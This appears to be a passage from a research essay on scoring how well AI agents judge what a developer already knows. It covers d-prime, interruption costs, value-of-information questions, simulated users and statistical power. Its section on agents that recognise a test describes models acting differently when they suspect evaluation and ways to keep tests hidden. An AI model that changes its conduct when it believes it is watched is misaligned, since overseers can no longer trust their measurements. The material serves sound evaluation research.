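*Signal detection theory* provides a way to score this. Telling the developer something she lacks is a *hit*, and telling her something she already knows is a *false alarm*. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains that the theory separates two things. *Sensitivity* is how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of case, and *bias* is how readily they say yes in general. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the standard measure of sensitivity, called d-prime, to score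 how well people tell AI teammates from human ones:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An agent that tells her things equally often in both kinds of case gets a *d′* of zero, however often it talks.

Suppose that two agents each face 40 cases in which she lacks the fact and 40 controls:

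| | Tells her when she lacks the fact | Tells her when she knows it | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 1.645 − 1.282 = 0.36 |
| Agent B | 30 of 40 (75%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0.674 + 1.282 = 1.96 |

If an agent had told her in all 40 cases where she needed to be told, *z* would be infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total, which changes the results here to 0.32 and 1.88.

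Agent A discloses more, and anyone who counted only the cases in which she needed telling would rank it first. But A behaves almost the same whether or not she knows the fact. About half of its messages (38 of 74) told her something new, which is also the share of cases in which she needed telling. Of B's 34 messages, 30 told her something new. B's behaviour depends on what she knows, so it must be using some information about that.

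This shows that B *uses* a better partner model, but A could have an excellent one and still report everything because it was instructed to. A's forecasts at the pauses would show whether it does. A needs a different instruction if those forecasts are good, but that won't be enough if they are poor.

Some current models behave much like agent A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, studied assistants that watch someone's desktop and offer help. The small model Qwen3-8B missed hardly any chances to help (99% recall), but most of its offers were false alarms (15% precision). When a separate small program decided when the model should speak, precision rose to 57% and recall fell only to 97%. The benchmark scored offers of help rather than disclosures of facts, and it used a model as the judge.

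### When is it worth telling her?

Agent B missed ten facts that the developer needed and agent A missed only two, so A may still be the safer colleague. This depends on what the facts are worth. An agent should tell her something when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that she lacks the fact, *L* is what it would cost her not to know it, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her.

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of her time and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance she has missed each of two facts. If a dead alert would cause her two hours of repairs, the expected loss is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, and the agent should tell her. If the wrong export time would delay her by five minutes, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, and the fact can wait for the report. A 2% chance that she doesn't know is enough to justify a message about the alert, but the chance has to be above 40% for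 the export time.

A careful agent will therefore deliberately raise some false alarms about dead alerts. Researchers should score high-stakes and low-stakes facts separately, or they will mistake the agent's caution for a failure to understand what she knows.

The same reasoning can settle the choice between A and B. In the 80 cases, A sends 40 more messages than B and prevents eight more missing facts, which is five extra messages per fact. If each message takes two minutes of her time, A is the better choice when a missing fact would take more than ten. In real work, though, she probably knows most of what an agent could tell her. With 400 known facts instead of 40, and the same rates, A would send 398 messages and B would send 70. A would then send 41 extra messages for each missing fact it prevented. Even if she still read A's messages after the first hundred, A would be the better choice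 only when a missing fact would take over 80 minutes of her time.

The costs also depend on timing. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this idea to Eric Horvitz's work on alerts that account for a person's attention. His approach weighs how critical a message is and how much harm a delay would do against where the person's attention is and how disruptive an interruption would be. The developer's agent could wait to tell her the export time until her meeting ends, when *c* is lower. It shouldn't wait to tell her about the alert if records have already stopped arriving.

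An unwanted intervention may also reduce people's trust, besides taking up their time. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people worked through scenarios with an assistant that takes initiative. Their trust fell sharply after the assistant misjudged just once how far to go without their approval, even though its work was correct. Their trust did not always recover when the assistant went back to behaving as they wanted. Language models acting as judges were fairly insensitive to such mistakes, so researchers would need people to estimate *c*.

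### The value of asking

When the agent can't tell what the developer knows, it can ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to do so. The agent estimates how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do, on average, after hearing the answer. The difference is the *value of information*, and the agent asks only if this outweighs the burden of asking.

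Suppose the developer asks the agent to "run the usual check on the old table". The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she hasn't heard about the switch and would want the new table checked, and a 20% chance that she wants a last look at the old one. Checking the right table earns 10 points and checking the wrong one earns none. The agent can expect 8 points if it checks the new table now and 10 if it asks first, so it should ask if the penalty for interrupting her is less than 2 points.

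Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the rivals to each task and had not tuned their own. These are Gemini's results on a mixture of guessing animals (1 point each) and diagnosing diseases (10 points each):

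| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty per question was highest, the best policy was to ask no questions, but the method still asked some. This may be partly because its calculation relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Dong and colleagues also set a fixed penalty per question instead of measuring how much questions burden people.

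The method covers asking and would need changes to cover telling. If the agent asks "Do you know that the alert is off?", it has already told her. So asking whether she knows a single fact is rarely better than mentioning it. Asking is more useful when her answer would change what the agent does, as with the choice of table.

### Waiting until a false belief gets in the way

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) scores staying silent as well as speaking up, though it tests a robot in a simulated home. In one episode, a person named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing as long as his mistake doesn't matter, but when he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should bring it to him from the refrigerator. In other episodes, the person needs help with an unstated goal.

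The main score averages two rates. One is how often the robot steps in at the right time when the person needs help, and the other is how often it stays silent throughout when they don't:

| | Steps in when needed | Stays silent when not needed | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 43.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 55.1% | 3.8% |
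| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 67.8% | 14.4% |

OneThinker, a model trained to reason about video, scored 50% without ever acting. GPT-5.4 scored only 55.1%, but it acted more than 20 times as often when the person needed help as when they didn't. It could evidently tell some of the cases apart but was very reluctant to act. The average score alone doesn't distinguish this reluctance from poor judgement, so sensitivity and bias need separate scores.

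MindClaw, Zhang and colleagues' own system, keeps a small ledger with one list of where objects are and another of where each person thinks the objects are. Without this ledger, its average fell to 61.4% and it completed no tasks. It also uses rules that the researchers derived from earlier successes and failures. Without these rules, it often did nothing when it should have recorded what a person believed.

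The robot's rule of waiting until a false belief causes trouble makes sense for the apples, because David finds out at once that he is wrong and loses very little. The developer's false belief about the alert won't cause her trouble until records have gone missing, and perhaps not even then. For an unseen side effect, a test should score the agent on whether it speaks up while she can still prevent the damage.

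### Questions that give the answer away

The pauses in the third step can spoil the fourth, because a developer who is asked about the alert may then check it, leaving the agent with nothing to disclose.

Well-designed questions give away less. Mei and colleagues required the wrong options in their quiz to be plausible, similar in length to the right one and clearly different from it. They showed one question at a time and didn't let people go back, so a later question couldn't help with an earlier one. For the alert, researchers could ask "What will happen if records stop arriving tonight?" and offer four believable outcomes. This also tests whether she understands what the change means. Most of the other questions should be about things that haven't changed, so that being asked about something isn't itself a sign of trouble.

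Researchers can also measure how much the questions reveal by pausing the task to ask them of only half of the developers, chosen at random. If 9 of the 20 developers who answered questions later open the alert settings, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without a pause, the questions probably gave some of them a hint. Researchers should then score disclosure only in the sessions without a pause and use the paused sessions to score the agent's forecasts.

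### Simulated users with perfect memories

Real developers are expensive, so researchers may want to use simulated users instead. But simulated users remember whatever they read, which is a serious flaw for this test. An agent that assumed users know everything they have seen would always be right about simulated users, even though this assumption is one of the mistakes the test should catch.

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty. Telling the models to act like people with limited memories generally made little difference. Making a model condense everything it had read into four short notes and answer from those alone helped more. More capable models don't solve the problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in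 *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found that the stronger of two Gemini models imitated the spread of schoolchildren's scores less realistically.

A simulated user may remember as much as people do but forget different things. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026) compared 27 models with 201 people who listened to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon. People got 46.7% of the questions completely right. Some models with a limited memory matched this average, but so did models that dropped facts at random, and no model came close to matching which questions people found hard.

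The models also made different kinds of mistakes from people. They usually left out true statements, while people also accepted false ones, particularly after hearing a second passage about something similar. A simulated developer with a limited memory would say she doesn't know when the export runs, but a real one might confuse it with another job and confidently say two o'clock. Her agent needs to notice the confident mistake more than the forgotten fact, because she won't ask about something she thinks she knows.

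Simulated users also make an agent's work easier in other ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do the same 165 customer service tasks as 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, supplied all their information at the start, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's score, because Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that testing with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

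Scores for a partner model should therefore come from real people. Simulated users are still useful for rehearsal, such as checking that an agent can find the evidence planted in each control. The program running the simulation should show each simulated user only the messages the developer is supposed to have opened. It should also remove or alter facts as often as real developers miss or confuse them.

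### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can tell when they are in a test, warns that this can invalidate a measurement. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the activations of six models, and in all six the probes distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. The paper also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess how well aligned a leading model was because the model so often mentioned being tested.

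In the developer's test, an agent that suspects it is being tested might report every change just to be safe. The controls would reveal this, because its false alarms would rise along with its hits. But they wouldn't reveal an agent that thinks harder about what the developer knows when it suspects a test, since it would have more hits and fewer false alarms.

The best way to keep the agent from recognising the test is probably to make the session as ordinary as possible, with a real project, a real developer and only a few arranged events. The researchers question only copies of the agent's session, so the working agent never sees a question about the developer's beliefs. They can also score some changes they didn't arrange, such as a setting the agent altered along the way. If the agent tells the developer about these much less reliably than about the arranged events, it may have recognised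 the arranged ones. If the agent's written reasoning mentions a test in some sessions, the researchers should report the results with and without those sessions.

### Too few events

A session that seems ordinary can't contain many dead alerts, so an afternoon's work might yield only four or five usable events. Running the same session many times doesn't help much, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows with a numerical example. An agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, which gives 400 results. If researchers treat these as 400 separate tasks, they get a standard error of 0.025 for the average score. The correct figure is 0.073, because 20 tasks are a small sample of all possible tasks, however often the agent repeats them. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would stay at about 0.07.

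Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance on an agent's results on a given set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that researchers need about nine runs per agent to detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a difference of one. But researchers would learn only which agent is better on those tasks.

Four events with one developer also give less information than four events with four developers, because a developer who skims everything will miss several facts in the same session. A developer can't take the same session twice, because the second time she would know to look at the alert.

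Researchers can detect smaller differences between agents with the same number of sessions if every agent faces the same tasks. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of 84 programming tasks in a game engine, comparing two models task by task could typically reveal a difference as small as 9.2 percentage points. Comparing only their overall averages would have required a difference of 18.3 points.

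Forty cases of each kind are enough to show that agents A and B differ, but too few to estimate either agent's *d′* precisely. If the cases are independent, the difference between their *d′* values is 1.59, with a standard error of about 0.55, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Agent A's *d′* is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.43, so the researchers couldn't say whether A takes any account of what the developer knows.
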